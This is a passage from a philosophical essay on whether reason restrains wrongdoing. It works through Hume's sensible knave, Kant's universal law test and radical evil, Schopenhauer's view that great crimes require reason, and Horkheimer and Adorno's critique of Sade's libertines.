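Hume confesses that if a man thinks the knave's reasoning needs an answer, it will be hard to find one that convinces him. If the thought of villainy causes him no reluctance, he has lost a considerable motive to virtue, and we should expect him to act accordingly. Hume then points to benefits of honesty such as peace of mind and the ability to look back on one's own conduct with satisfaction. Knaves, he says, intend to cheat moderately and in secret, but sooner or later they meet a temptation they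 can't resist, and then can't get out without ruin. Hume thinks even a knave who never gets caught is a dupe, because he has given up the enjoyment of a good character for "worthless toys and gewgaws".

That last reply can only impress someone who would enjoy having a good character, and the knave wouldn't. The warning about temptation only gives him a reason to be more careful. Hume can't call the knave irrational, because a careful knave has made no mistake about the facts or about the means to his ends. Hume saw this, which is why he began with a confession. He describes why honest people are glad to be honest, and he doesn't claim that his description would convert anyone else.

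### How Kant thinks reason moves us

Kant's disagreement with Hume starts with his account of the will. In *On Moral Principles*, an extract from his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he says that everything in nature works according to laws, but only rational beings can act according to their *idea* of a law, that is, on principles. Deriving actions from principles requires reason, so he concludes that the will is nothing but practical reason. If reason always determined a being's will, that being would choose only what is good. Human beings also have inclinations, so they can recognise what is good and do something else.

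The first part of Kant's *Groundwork*, in Project Gutenberg's *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, gives several examples of people who do the right thing. A shopkeeper charges everyone the same price, even a child he could easily cheat, but perhaps only because it is good for business. Another man has always enjoyed helping people, until his own grief extinguishes his sympathy. He then forces himself to help someone simply because it is his duty, and Kant thinks his helping has moral worth only at that point.

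Hume would ask what moved the grieving man if no passion did. Kant's answer is respect for the moral law. He admits that respect is a feeling but says reason produces it, since to recognise that a law binds me is already to respect it. So Kant can accept Hume's principle that only an impulse can hold back another impulse, but he rejects Hume's claim that reason cannot produce one.

Kant doesn't think observation can settle the matter. In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals (Part 2)*, he concedes that we can't find one certain example of a person acting from pure duty, because some other motive might always have been at work. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he appeals to what people believe about themselves. In his example, a prince orders a man, on pain of death, to give false evidence against an honest person. The man may not dare to say that he would refuse,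 but he will admit at once that he *could*. Kant thinks the man knows he can refuse because he knows he ought to. A Humean will say that the man is only guessing how strong his horror of the deed would prove.

### The universal law test

Kant argues that the moral law can't tell us to pursue something that people happen to want, because it would then bind only those who wanted it. Once he sets aside every such aim, he thinks only the idea of law as such remains, and a law holds for everyone. This gives him a test for maxims, the principles on which people actually act: we should act only on maxims that we could also will to be universal laws.

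In the second part of the *Groundwork*, Kant applies the test to a man who needs money. He knows he will never be able to repay a loan, and that nobody will lend to him unless he promises to repay by a fixed date.

1. His maxim is that when he thinks he is short of money, he will borrow some and promise to repay it, though he knows that he never will.
2. He imagines a world in which everyone in need acts on this maxim, as if by a law of nature.
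3. Nobody in that world would believe a promise to repay. People would laugh at it.
4. So the man is trying to get money by making a promise, while also willing a world in which no one could get money that way.

Kant argues that someone who makes a false promise can't coherently will that everyone do the same. A false promise works only while other people keep theirs, so whoever makes one relies on a rule and exempts himself from it. If every broker defrauded clients as Bernie Madoff did, nobody would trust a broker with money, and the fraud would be impossible. The maxim fails because of this contradiction, not because a world without trust would be unpleasant.

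The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe objected in "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958) that Kant's test is useless without a rule for which description of an action to use. A swindler could adopt the maxim of making false promises on Tuesdays, to people whose names begin with S, if he has once been chairman of the Nasdaq. Everyone could follow this maxim without harming trust, because hardly anyone would meet its conditions. A cleverer swindler would be better at devising such maxims, which is a serious problem for a philosopher who wants the test to restrain clever people.

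The usual reply is that a maxim has to be the principle a person really acts on. Madoff would have been just as happy to take money on a Wednesday, so Tuesday doesn't belong in his maxim. This reply rules out arbitrary details, but the sensible knave is a harder case because his policy really is to cheat only when it is safe. If everyone had this policy, lenders would know that any borrower who could safely cheat them would do so, and they would refuse to lend in just those cases. The knave would then have no safe chance to cheat, so his maxim fails for the same reason as the false promise.

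The test works less well on crimes that don't depend on trust. Atreus wanted revenge on his brother, and a world in which everyone takes revenge is possible. Kant would have to say that Atreus couldn't *will* such a world, since he would be exposed to other people's revenge. But a man who cared more about revenge than about his own safety might will it. Kant's other formula suits this case better. It tells us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, always as an end and never merely as a means. Reason would then set a final end itself, since every person would have to matter to every rational agent. Kant argues, roughly, that each of us regards our own rational nature as an end in itself, and that everyone else does so on the same ground. Many philosophers doubt that this gives me a reason to value your rational nature as well as my own, although modern Kantians have tried to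 repair the argument.

### The scoundrel, the devils and radical evil

Kant still did not expect clever people to be good. The *Groundwork* opens with the claim that only a good will is good without qualification. Intelligence, wit and judgement are good in many ways, but they can become extremely bad if the will that uses them is bad. The same is true of self-control and calm deliberation, which the ancients had praised without reservation. In Project Gutenberg's translation, "the coolness of a villain" makes him far more dangerous and more abominable in our eyes than he would have been without it. This is the amplification claim without the part about the largest crimes, which Schopenhauer later added while attacking Kant's ethics. Kant also says that ordinary people need no science or philosophy to know how to be honest and good, so he can't have thought that extra intelligence gave anyone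 much of a moral advantage.

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant considers the objection that a just republic would need a population of angels. He answers that even a "nation of devils" could set up a state, provided they had understanding. Each devil wants laws for his own protection but secretly wants to exempt himself from them. A well-designed constitution sets their selfish aims against each other, so that in public they behave as if they had no bad intentions. These devils are Hume's sensible knaves under good policing. Kant says that such a state can make a man a good citizen without making him morally good. The devils' intelligence leads them to obey the law only as long as breaking it is unprofitable, and Madoff profited from breaking it for years.

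Kant's devils are a thought experiment, and he denied that human beings could be like them. *Kant and Radical Evil* (2023) describes how he shocked some of his admirers in 1792 by publishing an essay on the evil in human nature. A year later the essay became the first part of *Religion within the Limits of Bare Reason*, where Kant ascribes to human beings both an original predisposition to good and a propensity to evil. He calls the evil "radical" because it lies at the root of character, but it can be ordinary.

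Kant rejects two explanations of evil. Bodily desires alone can't explain it, because they would make us mere animals, and animals do no wrong. Nor can a reason that has thrown off the moral law and wills evil as such, because that would make us devils. He concludes that everyone has both the moral law and self-love as motives, and that a bad person puts self-love first, obeying the law only as far as self-love permits. Madoff's statement in court fits this description well. Kant must then explain how a propensity to evil can be both innate and our own fault, and *Kant on the Radical Evil of Human Nature* notes that philosophers have often questioned whether the thesis is coherent.

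Critics have also complained that Kant leaves no room for people who do wrong *because* it is wrong. *Kant on the Limits of Human Evil* defends Kant's denial that human beings can be devilish, but argues that he can still account for people who choose evil as evil. It also argues that his theory of the passions helps to explain evil that destroys the evildoer. Medea, for example, may know that her plan violates the moral law and will make her miserable, yet put revenge above both morality and her own happiness. Kant, unlike the Stoics, does not have to say that she miscalculated.

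In a footnote to the *Religion*, Kant says that the most rational being in the world might still need inclinations to move it. It might reason superbly about how to get the largest sum of what it wanted without even suspecting that there is a moral law. Kant therefore treats the capacity to be moved by that law as a further predisposition, which he calls "personality", and which we can't infer from a being's ability to reason. So he accepts the neutrality claim for calculating reason, however powerful, and rejects it only for pure practical reason, which he believes human beings also have.

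### An effective and consistent villain

Hume can find no fault in the reasoning of a swindler who gets his facts right, plans well, feels nothing for his victims and dies rich at ninety. In the appendix on moral sentiment, Hume contrasts Oedipus, who killed his father without knowing who he was, with Nero, who knew every relevant fact when he killed his mother Agrippina. We detest Nero because we have feelings he had hardened himself against, not because we know something he didn't. Hume can condemn the swindler in the same way, but the condemnation gives the swindler no reason he would recognise. Hume even has to grant the swindler some merit for his forethought and judgement. As *Hume's Ethics* (2023) explains, Hume judges whole characters by how useful or agreeable their qualities are to the person himself or to others, and he lists forethought and judgement among the useful ones.

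Kant would deny that the swindler is consistent. The swindler chooses his means well, but he relies on a rule that he breaks, and he could know this if he were honest with himself. Kant, unlike Hume, can therefore say that the swindler acts wrongly by the standard of his own reason.

But the swindler can reply that he wanted money and never wanted his policy to become a law for everyone. He can want money and hope that other people keep their promises without contradicting himself. The contradiction appears only if he must be able to will his maxim for everybody, which Kant assumes in the false-promise example. Kant has to show that any agent who acts on principles is already committed to that requirement. If he can't, the swindler is in the same position as Hume's knave, whom no argument can persuade because he lacks the concern it would have to appeal to.

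Kant's position also depends on his claim that every human being, even the worst, is aware of the moral law and feels some respect for it. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he says that a person with no moral feeling would be morally dead, and barely human. Hume believed something similar about sympathy, but his theory of reason would still hold if a few people had none. Kant would find it much harder to explain an able adult who understood the moral law completely and felt nothing, because on his account respect follows from understanding the law.

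## Schopenhauer's claim that great crimes require reason

Arthur Schopenhauer (1788–1860) thought moral feeling does not come from reason, so he could easily explain an able adult who understands morality but feels nothing. He built his philosophy on Kant's theory of knowledge, but he believed Kant had gone badly wrong in deriving virtue from reason. He writes in *On the Basis of Morality* (1840, trans. A. B. Bullock) that "reasonable" and "vicious" go very well together, and that "great, far-reaching crimes are only possible from their union." Kant had said that coolness makes a villain more dangerous, but Schopenhauer goes further by claiming that the largest crimes require reason.

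Schopenhauer wrote the essay for a competition held by the Royal Danish Society of the Sciences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arthur Schopenhauer* reports that it was the only entry but did not win. The Society complained that he had not answered the question and had gravely disrespected eminent philosophers. The complaint about disrespect is understandable, since the published text calls Hegel a "stupid and clumsy charlatan".

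### What reason adds to cleverness

Schopenhauer distinguishes understanding from reason. Understanding is the grasp of cause and effect. Animals have it in varying degrees, and cleverness or cunning in people is a high degree of the same ability. Reason, which he thinks only human beings have, is the ability to form concepts, which are general ideas fixed by words. To form the concept of a ruminant, for example, we ignore whatever is peculiar to the sheep, the ox, the stag and the camel.

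Schopenhauer holds that concepts change how we act because they free us from the present. An animal responds to what it perceives, much as iron responds to a magnet, but a person can act on something that happened ten years ago or that he expects next spring, so an onlooker often can't tell what his motive is. Schopenhauer attributes foresight, deliberate intention and organised cooperation to this ability, and his argument about crime builds on it.

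1. Reason is the ability to think in concepts.
2. Someone who thinks in concepts can make a plan and keep to it when something tempting or frightening comes along.
3. This ability works equally well whatever the plan is for. A person can draw every conclusion correctly and still follow a thoroughly selfish or unjust principle.
4. Great crimes take long planning and self-control.
5. So a great crime requires both reason and a bad will.

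Step 3 supports the compatibility claim, and steps 4 and 5 add the strong form of the amplification claim. But the argument doesn't establish neutrality, since a Kantian can agree that planning can serve any purpose and still hold that reason does something else too.

Schopenhauer also distinguishes understanding from reason, two abilities that the word "intelligence" usually covers. He tells the story of Princess Isabella, a daughter of Philip II of Spain, who vowed not to put on a clean chemise until the town of Ostend fell, and kept her word for three years. Making the vow showed a lack of understanding, but keeping it was reasonable in his sense, because she followed a principle consistently. A quick-witted thief who always steals on impulse has understanding but lacks this kind of reason. A great criminal needs understanding to devise a plan and reason to carry it out.

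### The conqueror and the man who leaves his debts unpaid

Schopenhauer had made the same argument more than twenty years earlier, in an appendix on Kant to his main work, *The World as Will and Representation*, published in December 1818. It describes a bad man who schemes his way to a throne, outwits the neighbouring states and conquers them one by one, never letting respect for right or a sense of humanity distract him. He condemns millions to misery and death, but he rewards his helpers lavishly and forgets nothing. Schopenhauer asks who could deny that such a man acts rationally. Many readers must have thought of Napoleon, who had been in exile on St Helena for three years.

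In the appendix, Schopenhauer says that wickedness "only becomes really terrible in this conjunction" with reason, which is a claim about degree. A little later he describes a kind man who can't see anyone in trouble without helping, even at some sacrifice, but who leaves his debts unpaid. He says such a person is quite incapable of great crimes because he lacks the necessary planning and self-control. Schopenhauer had therefore already made the stronger claim, that great crimes require reason, in 1818.

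Someone without firm principles will not become very good either, because he will act on the vicious impulses that everyone has now and then. In the 1840 essay Schopenhauer compares principles to a reservoir. Compassion doesn't flow at every moment, so a good person forms the rule of harming no one and relies on it when the feeling is absent. Reason therefore helps people carry out good intentions as well as bad ones. Schopenhauer's argument doesn't support the claim that people mostly use reason to do harm, which Cotta makes in the speech that Schopenhauer cites under Cicero's name.

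Schopenhauer also gives examples of people who acted nobly but unreasonably. One man gives a beggar today what he will need more urgently himself tomorrow. Another gives money he owes a creditor to a person in distress. Coriolanus, a Roman general who had joined Rome's enemies, spent years preparing his revenge on the city, then gave it up when his mother and wife wept, and died as a result. Arnold von Winkelried, a Swiss hero, clasped the enemy's spears to his own body so that his countrymen could win. Schopenhauer thinks nobody would praise these acts as reasonable.

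Some of Schopenhauer's examples support his theory better than others. Coriolanus fits it well, since he dropped a long-considered plan because of what he saw and heard that day. But Winkelried wanted his side to win and chose an effective means. His act looks unreasonable only if reason requires people to look after themselves, and Schopenhauer cannot assume that, because he says reason serves any maxim. The man who helps the beggar is unreasonable in Schopenhauer's sense if he forgot about tomorrow, but if he thought about tomorrow and gave the money anyway, he was simply generous. In such cases Schopenhauer seems to confuse reason with prudence about one's own interests.

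### Whether large crimes need a planner

Schopenhauer doesn't say what makes a crime "great". If he means the amount of harm, his claim is false. In 1990 a man thrown out of the Happy Land social club in the Bronx came back with petrol and set fire to the entrance, killing 87 people. He had to think of the petrol and fetch it, but this took no lengthy planning and very little self-control.

The claim is more plausible for crimes that last. In a footnote elsewhere in the 1840 essay, Schopenhauer cites an estimate from an 1839 book that slave traders were still importing about 150,000 new slaves a year, and that more than 200,000 others died during capture or on the voyage. No one could do that in a rage, because it took ships, credit, contracts and captains who arrived when their buyers expected them. Madoff's fraud is a smaller example. But limiting the claim to such crimes makes it easy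 to defend and also rather obvious, since a crime that consists of many coordinated steps needs someone to coordinate them.

The person who plans a great crime need not be the one with the worst intentions. Hassan (2024), in *The Poison in the Snake's Fang*, discusses Oskar Dirlewanger, a violent drunk who commanded an SS battalion made up largely of convicted criminals. In 1944 he took part in the Wola massacre in Warsaw, which killed 40,000 to 50,000 Polish men, women and children, most of them within two days. Whatever his own ability to plan, Dirlewanger had men and weapons because other people had organised an army and a war. Schopenhauer's conqueror has both a bad will and a superb power of planning, but in a large organisation these can come from different people.

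Hassan contrasts Schopenhauer with the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who thought that dutiful and unimaginative officials can commit enormous crimes without evil intentions. Schopenhauer could answer that "vicious" covers selfishness as well as cruelty, so an official who arranges deportations because he wants a promotion counts as vicious. This answer would work less well for an official who wanted nothing for himself and believed he was doing his duty.

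### What the word "reasonable" proves

Schopenhauer supports his view by appealing to language, saying that people have distinguished reasonable from virtuous conduct in every language and that before Kant it never occurred to anyone to equate the two. The historical claim is wrong, because the Stoics defined virtue as right reason. Cicero, whom Schopenhauer cites in support, is one source for this definition. Schopenhauer treats Stoic ethics as merely a guide to a reasonable life, which is not how the Stoics saw it.

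Ordinary usage is also less uniform than he claims. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls observes that a proposal can be perfectly rational, given one side's strong bargaining position, and still be highly unreasonable, where "reasonable" means something like "fair". And even if speakers of every language used the word as Schopenhauer says, we would learn only what they mean by it, just as centuries of people calling whales fish gave zoologists no evidence that whales are fish.

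Kant can reply that the conqueror is reasonable only in the sense that he calculates well. He is still unreasonable in the moral sense, because he acts on a principle he couldn't will for everyone. Kant had already separated calculating reason from moral reason, so the conqueror doesn't refute him.

Schopenhauer's better argument against Kant is about motives. Kant's test requires a man to look for a law that everyone could follow. Schopenhauer objects that this wouldn't occur to him unless something had already moved him to care about it, and that he would otherwise go on pursuing his own advantage. Schopenhauer thinks a moral motive has to affect people without their looking for it, and has to be strong enough to overcome selfishness. He says Kant's abstract law would be "about as serviceable as a syringe in a great fire". This is close to Hume's argument, and Kant would again answer that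 recognising the law produces respect for it. Schopenhauer makes that answer look psychologically unlikely, though he doesn't prove it false.

Schopenhauer also argues that Kant's test tacitly depends on self-interest. Kant says that a man can't will a world in which nobody helps anyone, since he may need help himself one day. Schopenhauer replies that this gives the man a selfish reason to be kind, which would be a good basis for politics but a worthless one for ethics. The objection is fair against that example. It has less force against Kant's example of the false promise, which relies on a contradiction in the policy, and it doesn't apply to his rule that we must treat people as ends.

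### Egoism, malice and compassion

Schopenhauer traces our ends to three basic incentives rather than to reason. He argues that every motive concerns the welfare or suffering of either the agent or another being, and he derives the incentives from this. Egoism is the desire for one's own welfare, malice the desire for another's suffering, and compassion the desire for another's welfare. The scheme has room for a fourth, the desire for one's own suffering. Hassan notes that Schopenhauer later added it "in the interest of systematic consistency" and connected it with asceticism rather than morality.

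Schopenhauer thinks everyone has all three incentives, in very different proportions, and that egoism is the strongest in most people. To exaggerate its strength, he suggests that many men could kill someone just to grease their boots with the victim's fat, then wonders whether this is an exaggeration. The egoist harms people when it is useful to him, but would be just as content to get what he wants without harming them. The malicious person wants the harm itself and may even ruin himself to cause it.

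Schopenhauer claims to prove that only compassion gives an action moral worth. Some actions have moral worth, he says, and they can't come from malice or egoism, so they must come from compassion. The proof works only if these three are the only possible motives. A woman who keeps a promise to her dead father, when nobody alive will benefit, seems to act for no one's welfare. Kant would say that she acts from respect for the moral law. Schopenhauer rules this out in advance with his axiom that every motive concerns welfare or suffering.

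Schopenhauer distinguishes two degrees of compassion. The lower, which is the source of justice, stops us from hurting others, and the higher makes us help them. For example, a person who finds a valuable object and wants to keep it may give it back once he pictures the owner's distress. He doesn't need a chain of reasoning to do this, although he may need a firm principle when picturing the distress doesn't move him.

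Schopenhauer thinks the proportions of the three incentives are inborn and fixed. The wicked man is born with his wickedness, as a snake is born with its fangs, and nobody can argue him out of it. Teaching can only correct his beliefs about how to get what he wants. He says the American prisons of his day tried to teach criminals that honest work leads to prosperity more easily than theft does. If the lesson succeeds, the thief stops stealing but remains as selfish as before.

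Schopenhauer's evidence for fixed characters is poor. He argues that if moral instruction worked, older people would on average be better than younger ones, and he thinks they plainly are not. He admits that most convicts are young, but explains that a criminal tendency soon shows itself. With that explanation, his theory fits a prison population of either age. His argument about reason doesn't require characters to be fixed, since upbringing might change what people want, as Plato and Aristotle believed, even if reasoning can't.

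If character is fixed, people don't become good by being clever. Clever people could still be more likely to be good, because cleverness and compassion might tend to occur together from birth. Schopenhauer offers no observations either way. He also says that better judgement improves the conduct of people who are already kind. For instance, someone who hides a criminal out of pity may come to see the harm this does to others.

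### Whether reason could cure malice

Malice is the hardest case for anyone who hopes that reasoning will improve people, because a selfish person can at least learn that honesty serves his interests. Hassan argues that Schopenhauer was right to treat malice as a distinct motive, and that it is more common than we like to think, ranging from teasing and practical jokes to torture. He adds that fear of punishment often prevents its worst forms. Malice can also be deliberate, and a malicious person who reasons well can do more harm and keep doing it for longer.

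But Schopenhauer also says that malicious people are in torment themselves. Their desires are so violent that nothing satisfies them, and they try to relieve their own pain by looking at someone else's. Julian Young, another of his interpreters, concludes that malice is a hidden form of egoism, because the sadist uses his victim's pain as a means to his own relief.

If Young is right, the sadist hurts people as a means of calming himself, and reason could in principle find him a better one, such as a drug that harmed nobody. If the victim's pain is his final end, the drug might make him feel better, but he would still want to hurt people. Hassan proposes that a person at first hurts others to soothe himself and gradually comes to want their pain for its own sake, while the relief becomes a by-product. He grants that Schopenhauer gives no detailed account of this change. People acquire other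 tastes in a similar way, but the proposal is hard to reconcile with Schopenhauer's doctrine that character is fixed. If habit can turn selfishness into cruelty, Schopenhauer needs to explain why a different habit couldn't turn it into something better. He could say that habit only brings out a cruelty that was already there, but it is hard to see how anyone could check this.

In a late work, Schopenhauer claims that no animal tortures just for the sake of torturing. Hassan notes that cats may be a counterexample, but thinks humans could still be capable of greater malice because their minds are more complex. If so, reason makes some malicious desires possible, as well as supplying the means to act on them. For example, nobody can want to destroy a man's reputation without the concept of a reputation. The same concept also allows someone to want to restore it, so concepts widen the range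 of things people can want without favouring the bad ones.

### A kind of knowledge that reasoning does not give

So far Schopenhauer's view seems similar to Hume's, except that he has a lower opinion of people. But he also thinks good people know something that bad people don't.

1. Things can be many only if they occupy different places or times.
2. Kant showed that space and time belong to our way of perceiving the world and not to the world as it is in itself.
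3. So reality in itself is not many. A single thing, which Schopenhauer calls "will", appears to us as all the separate people and animals.
4. A compassionate person makes less of the difference between himself and others than most people do. He is therefore right, and the egoist is under an illusion.

He sums up the good person's insight in a Sanskrit formula, *tat tvam asi*, "that art thou".

The third step is doubtful even for someone who accepts Kant's theory of space and time. If number applies only to things in space and time, reality in itself is neither one nor many. Also, if I help you because you are really me, my compassion looks like egoism with a bigger self. Schopenhauer avoids this problem in his psychology, where he insists that we feel another's pain as *his*, in his person, and never suppose that it is our own. But that observation is hard to reconcile with his metaphysics.

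Schopenhauer's view, like Plato's, makes wickedness a kind of ignorance, but one that no amount of study removes. He says that a morally noble person of little intelligence shows the deepest wisdom and puts to shame a learned genius whose heart is cold. As Hassan explains, compassion requires only intuitive knowledge of the unity of all beings, without any philosophy, which is why it can be an everyday event. Knowing the philosophy is also not enough to make someone compassionate. Less than three years after publishing his main work, Schopenhauer got into an angry shoving match with a seamstress who had been talking loudly outside his rooms, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records that he lost the resulting lawsuit.

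Schopenhauer therefore separates virtue from both reason and understanding. Reason handles concepts, and understanding traces causes in space and time, so neither makes a person feel that he and his neighbour are one. But he doesn't separate virtue from knowledge altogether. He even thinks wicked people feel remorse because they dimly suspect that the tormentor and the tormented are the same. Hassan considers this an overstatement. Wicked people may often feel such remorse, but people with psychopathic personality disorders are evidence that they don't always.

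Hassan also discusses a further objection, raised by the American philosopher Sandra Shapshay. Schopenhauer ranks malice as morally worse than egoism, but if wickedness consists in not seeing that all beings are one, the egoist and the malicious person fail equally. Hassan replies that the malicious person draws the boundary between himself and others even more sharply, although in another way he sees more than the egoist. Hassan imagines both of them in a version of Stanley Milgram's experiment, giving what they believe are electric shocks to a learner. Afterwards they find out that the learner was an actor who felt nothing. The malicious participant would be badly disappointed, because he had wanted someone to feel real pain, whereas the egoist never cared whether the pain was real.

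Hassan's example is a problem for anyone who expects a fuller understanding of other people to make us kinder. A torturer may read faces much better than a kind but obtuse neighbour, and he uses what he reads. Schopenhauer has to say that the torturer still fails to grasp that the pain is in some sense his own. Schopenhauer can state this insight, but on his own account a learned man may know the statement and live as if it were false. The only sign that someone has really grasped it is compassion. Aristotle had the same difficulty with the clever rogue.

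## Adorno and Horkheimer's reading of Sade

In 1944 Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, two German philosophers living in exile in California, argued that reason as the modern world understands it can't refute the villains of the Marquis de Sade's novel *Juliette* (1797–1801). Like Schopenhauer's torturer, these characters understand what their victims feel and enjoy it. The novel is about two orphaned sisters. Justine stays virtuous and suffers for it, while Juliette robs, poisons and murders her way to a fortune. Her friends include a government minister, the chief of police of Rome and the Pope, and between crimes they make long speeches to prove that they are right.

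We shouldn't assume that Sade agreed with his characters. During the Terror he presided over a district assembly in Paris, protected his parents-in-law, and went to prison for being too moderate. But we can judge the characters' arguments without knowing what he thought of them.

### What the libertines argue

Sade's libertines take their main argument from nature. When Juliette asks the Pope to defend murder, he replies that nature must destroy to create, and that a killer only changes the form of matter that nature will reuse. Dorval, who leads a gang of Paris thieves, adds that nature gave the strong the means to rob the weak, so robbery is natural. He says that a weak man who defends himself does wrong, because he departs from the character nature gave him.

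The Pope cannot show that people may destroy things just by pointing out that nature does. He also needs the premise that people may do whatever nature does, and that permits too much, since nature also heals wounds and makes most parents love their children. Sade wrote in a poem that monsters and scoundrels are as dear to nature as good people. If so, nature gives us no more reason to commit crimes than to be charitable. Dorval's argument is worse, because he contradicts himself. If everything that happens is natural, then so is the weak man's resistance, and nobody can act against his nature. If only some things are natural, Dorval has to explain how we can tell which, and he seems to call whatever suits him natural.

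Not all of the libertines' favourite philosophers shared the libertines' conclusions. Art and Popular Culture's *Juliette (novel)* quotes a line recommending the "great theses" of Spinoza, Vanini and Baron d'Holbach, who wrote *The System of Nature*. D'Holbach thought nature was nothing but matter obeying laws, and he concluded that people should be just and kind because it would make them happy.

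The libertines also argue from custom. They list peoples who have allowed theft, incest or the killing of children, and conclude that our own prohibitions are local prejudices. But people can disagree about a question that has a right answer, as they have about what causes plague. The list counts against the view that morality is obvious to everybody, but it gives no one a reason to commit crimes, because if customs have no authority, the libertines' own customs have none either.

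The libertines also argue that everyone is born alone. They say that because I feel my own pleasure and never your pain, my slightest pleasure should matter more to me than your worst agony. Hume wrote that a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched does not go against reason, but the libertines go further and claim that reason recommends such a preference. Yet Juliette doesn't feel tomorrow's pain today either, and she still takes care to avoid being hanged. If she just happens to care about her own future, that doesn't prove anything about what other people should care about. The victims' pain also matters to the libertines, who go to great trouble to cause it.

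Finally, they recommend committing crimes calmly. Juliette advises thinking a plan over for several days and asking what might betray you, as soberly as if you were sure to be discovered. She says a murderer should keep a composed face, which he can do only once the habit of crime has silenced his conscience. This advice would help a murderer, so it supports the amplification claim. But it assumes that he has already chosen his end, and a surgeon needs the same composure. Juliette's friend Clairwil goes further and calls pity a weakness that philosophy should remove. She doesn't explain why philosophy should remove pity but not lust or greed, which are also feelings.

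Juliette does not always stay calm. According to *Juliette (novel)* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the minister Saint-Fond tells her he plans a famine that would wipe out half the population of France. She shudders, he notices, and she has to flee Paris.

Juliette needs to show only that reason does not forbid crime, and this is the claim that interests Horkheimer and Adorno. None of these arguments proves the stronger claim that reason favours crime.

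### Reason as a system

Adorno and Horkheimer discuss Sade in "Excursus II: Juliette or Enlightenment and Morality", a chapter of *Dialectic of Enlightenment*. The book first appeared in 1944 as *Philosophical Fragments*, which became the subtitle of the enlarged 1947 edition (introduction to *Dialectic of Enlightenment at 80*, Berlin Journal of Critical Theory, 2025). They use "enlightenment" to mean the whole process by which people replaced myth with calculation in order to control nature. They think this process began before Homer, long before the eighteenth-century movement of the same name.

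Horkheimer and Adorno start from Kant's definition of enlightenment as the ability to use one's understanding without direction from another person, which leaves reason to direct it. But according to Kant's theory of knowledge, they say, reason only arranges what we know into a consistent system, with particular truths under general ones. It has no goal of its own. By the strict standards of enlightenment, anyone who claims a rational insight into what is worth pursuing is deluded. They compare science's view of people to an insurance company's view of life and death. Who dies makes no difference to the company, as long as the number of deaths stays in proportion to what it owes.

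They then argue that the principles of this system are those of self-preservation. A system of beliefs has to fit the facts. They say sudden death is the clearest sign of unsystematic thinking, because outside a laboratory a bad fit means that a bridge collapses, a crop fails or a medicine makes people ill.

This step is weaker. Fatal mistakes show that we usually need true beliefs to stay alive, but not that staying alive is the purpose of reasoning. If reason sets no goals, it doesn't set survival as a goal either, as Hume accepted. Horkheimer and Adorno partly admit this difficulty. They write that once all feelings are equal for reason, self-preservation only *seems* to offer the most plausible rule, and they connect its importance with a market economy in which people have to fend for themselves. Their claim about self-preservation therefore describes a kind of society better than it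 describes reason.

Horkheimer and Adorno next consider Kant's attempt to derive a duty of mutual respect from a law of reason. They call it the most cautious such attempt in Western philosophy but say that nothing in his critical philosophy supports it. By enlightened standards, they argue, a businessman who gave up a profit out of respect for the mere form of the law would be superstitious and a fool. Kant called our awareness of the moral law "a fact of reason". They reply that facts count for nothing where they don't exist. Juliette does not respect the moral law, and pointing out that Justine does gives her no reason to change.

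Kant acknowledges in the *Critique of Practical Reason* that no deduction can prove the moral law. But he would deny that awareness of this law is a quirk only some people have, and he might well point to Juliette's shudder as evidence that she has it too. Hume would call the shudder sympathy, and the scene is consistent with either reading.

Horkheimer and Adorno conclude that reason is an organ of calculation and planning, and "neutral with regard to ends". They say that reason, considered apart from who uses it, has no more affinity with violence than with mediation. They find the same planning without a goal in Sade's orgies, where everyone has an assigned position and nobody is idle. They liken these orgies to a modern sports team in which each player knows his role and a substitute is waiting. They think the organisation matters more than the pleasure in both.

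Adorno and Horkheimer see fascism as the political form of this kind of reason. In their account, the nineteenth-century businessman kept up Kantian respect because his own class was watching him. Fascism no longer needs such supervision and treats human beings as things. They acknowledge that this violates Kant's moral law but say it is all the more deeply in accord with pure reason.

If reason is neutral, the last remark goes too far, because a neutral tool fits a hospital just as well as a concentration camp. Adorno and Horkheimer's argument supports only the claim that someone guided solely by calculating reason would find nothing in it to stop him from taking part in Nazi crimes. Historians and psychologists would have to establish whether the people who did take part were like that.

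### Apathy, Nietzsche and pity

Horkheimer and Adorno set passages from Kant and Sade side by side. Kant says that virtue requires "apathy", by which he means that reason must govern our feelings and inclinations, and he distrusts enthusiasm even for good causes. Sade's Clairwil praises the same composure in vice. The passages show that self-command can serve a vicious person like Juliette as well as a good one, as Kant himself had said, but they do not show that his moral principle would serve her too.

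Horkheimer and Adorno compare Sade's views on the strong and the weak with those of the German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche. Sade's libertine Noirceuil says that the weak invented brotherhood when priests happened to have power. Nietzsche likewise traced Christian morality to the resentment of people who couldn't defend themselves. But Nietzsche was willing to excuse terrible crimes if their aims were lofty, whereas Juliette admires a racketeer as much as a minister, although the racketeer has fewer victims. Horkheimer and Adorno think she is more consistent than Nietzsche, whom they mock for wanting to see the petty thief hanged while treating imperial conquests as historic missions. They say German fascism took the cult of strength to its absurd conclusion. They don't mention here that Nietzsche despised German nationalism and antisemitism.

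Sade's characters and Nietzsche condemn pity, and Kant also thought it lacked the dignity of virtue. He preferred a general benevolence towards the human race. Horkheimer and Adorno object that calculating reason supports general benevolence no better than it supports pity for one beggar, since it does not favour the general over the particular. This is a better criticism of Kant than the comparison with Clairwil. Their own complaint about pity is that it is "always too little", because it helps the beggar but accepts the arrangements that produce beggars. The complaint is partly directed at Schopenhauer, whom Horkheimer had admired early in his career. Schopenhauer regarded the hope of a humane social order as a presumptuous delusion, but Horkheimer and Adorno would not give up that hope.

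Juliette is also less rational than she thinks. She insists that God doesn't exist and calls sacrilege childish, but still enjoys it. Horkheimer and Adorno call this enjoyment her one superstition. Her friend Sbrigani, who puts off every pleasure until he is rich, seems more modern to them.

Adorno and Horkheimer explain cruelty through psychology rather than logic. They say that people have to suppress their own fear and weakness to become strong, and that seeing these in someone else enrages them. They explain men's hatred of women and the hatred of Jews in this way. On this account, the wish to be cruel comes from what civilisation has done to people's feelings, not from reason, but reason provides no grounds for rejecting it. That fits the neutrality claim, but it makes Juliette a poor example of what reason produces by itself, since her desires come from elsewhere.

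### No fundamental argument against murder

Near the end of the chapter, Horkheimer and Adorno argue that progressive thinkers in particular still vilify Sade and Nietzsche because both openly proclaimed "the impossibility of deriving from reason a fundamental argument against murder".

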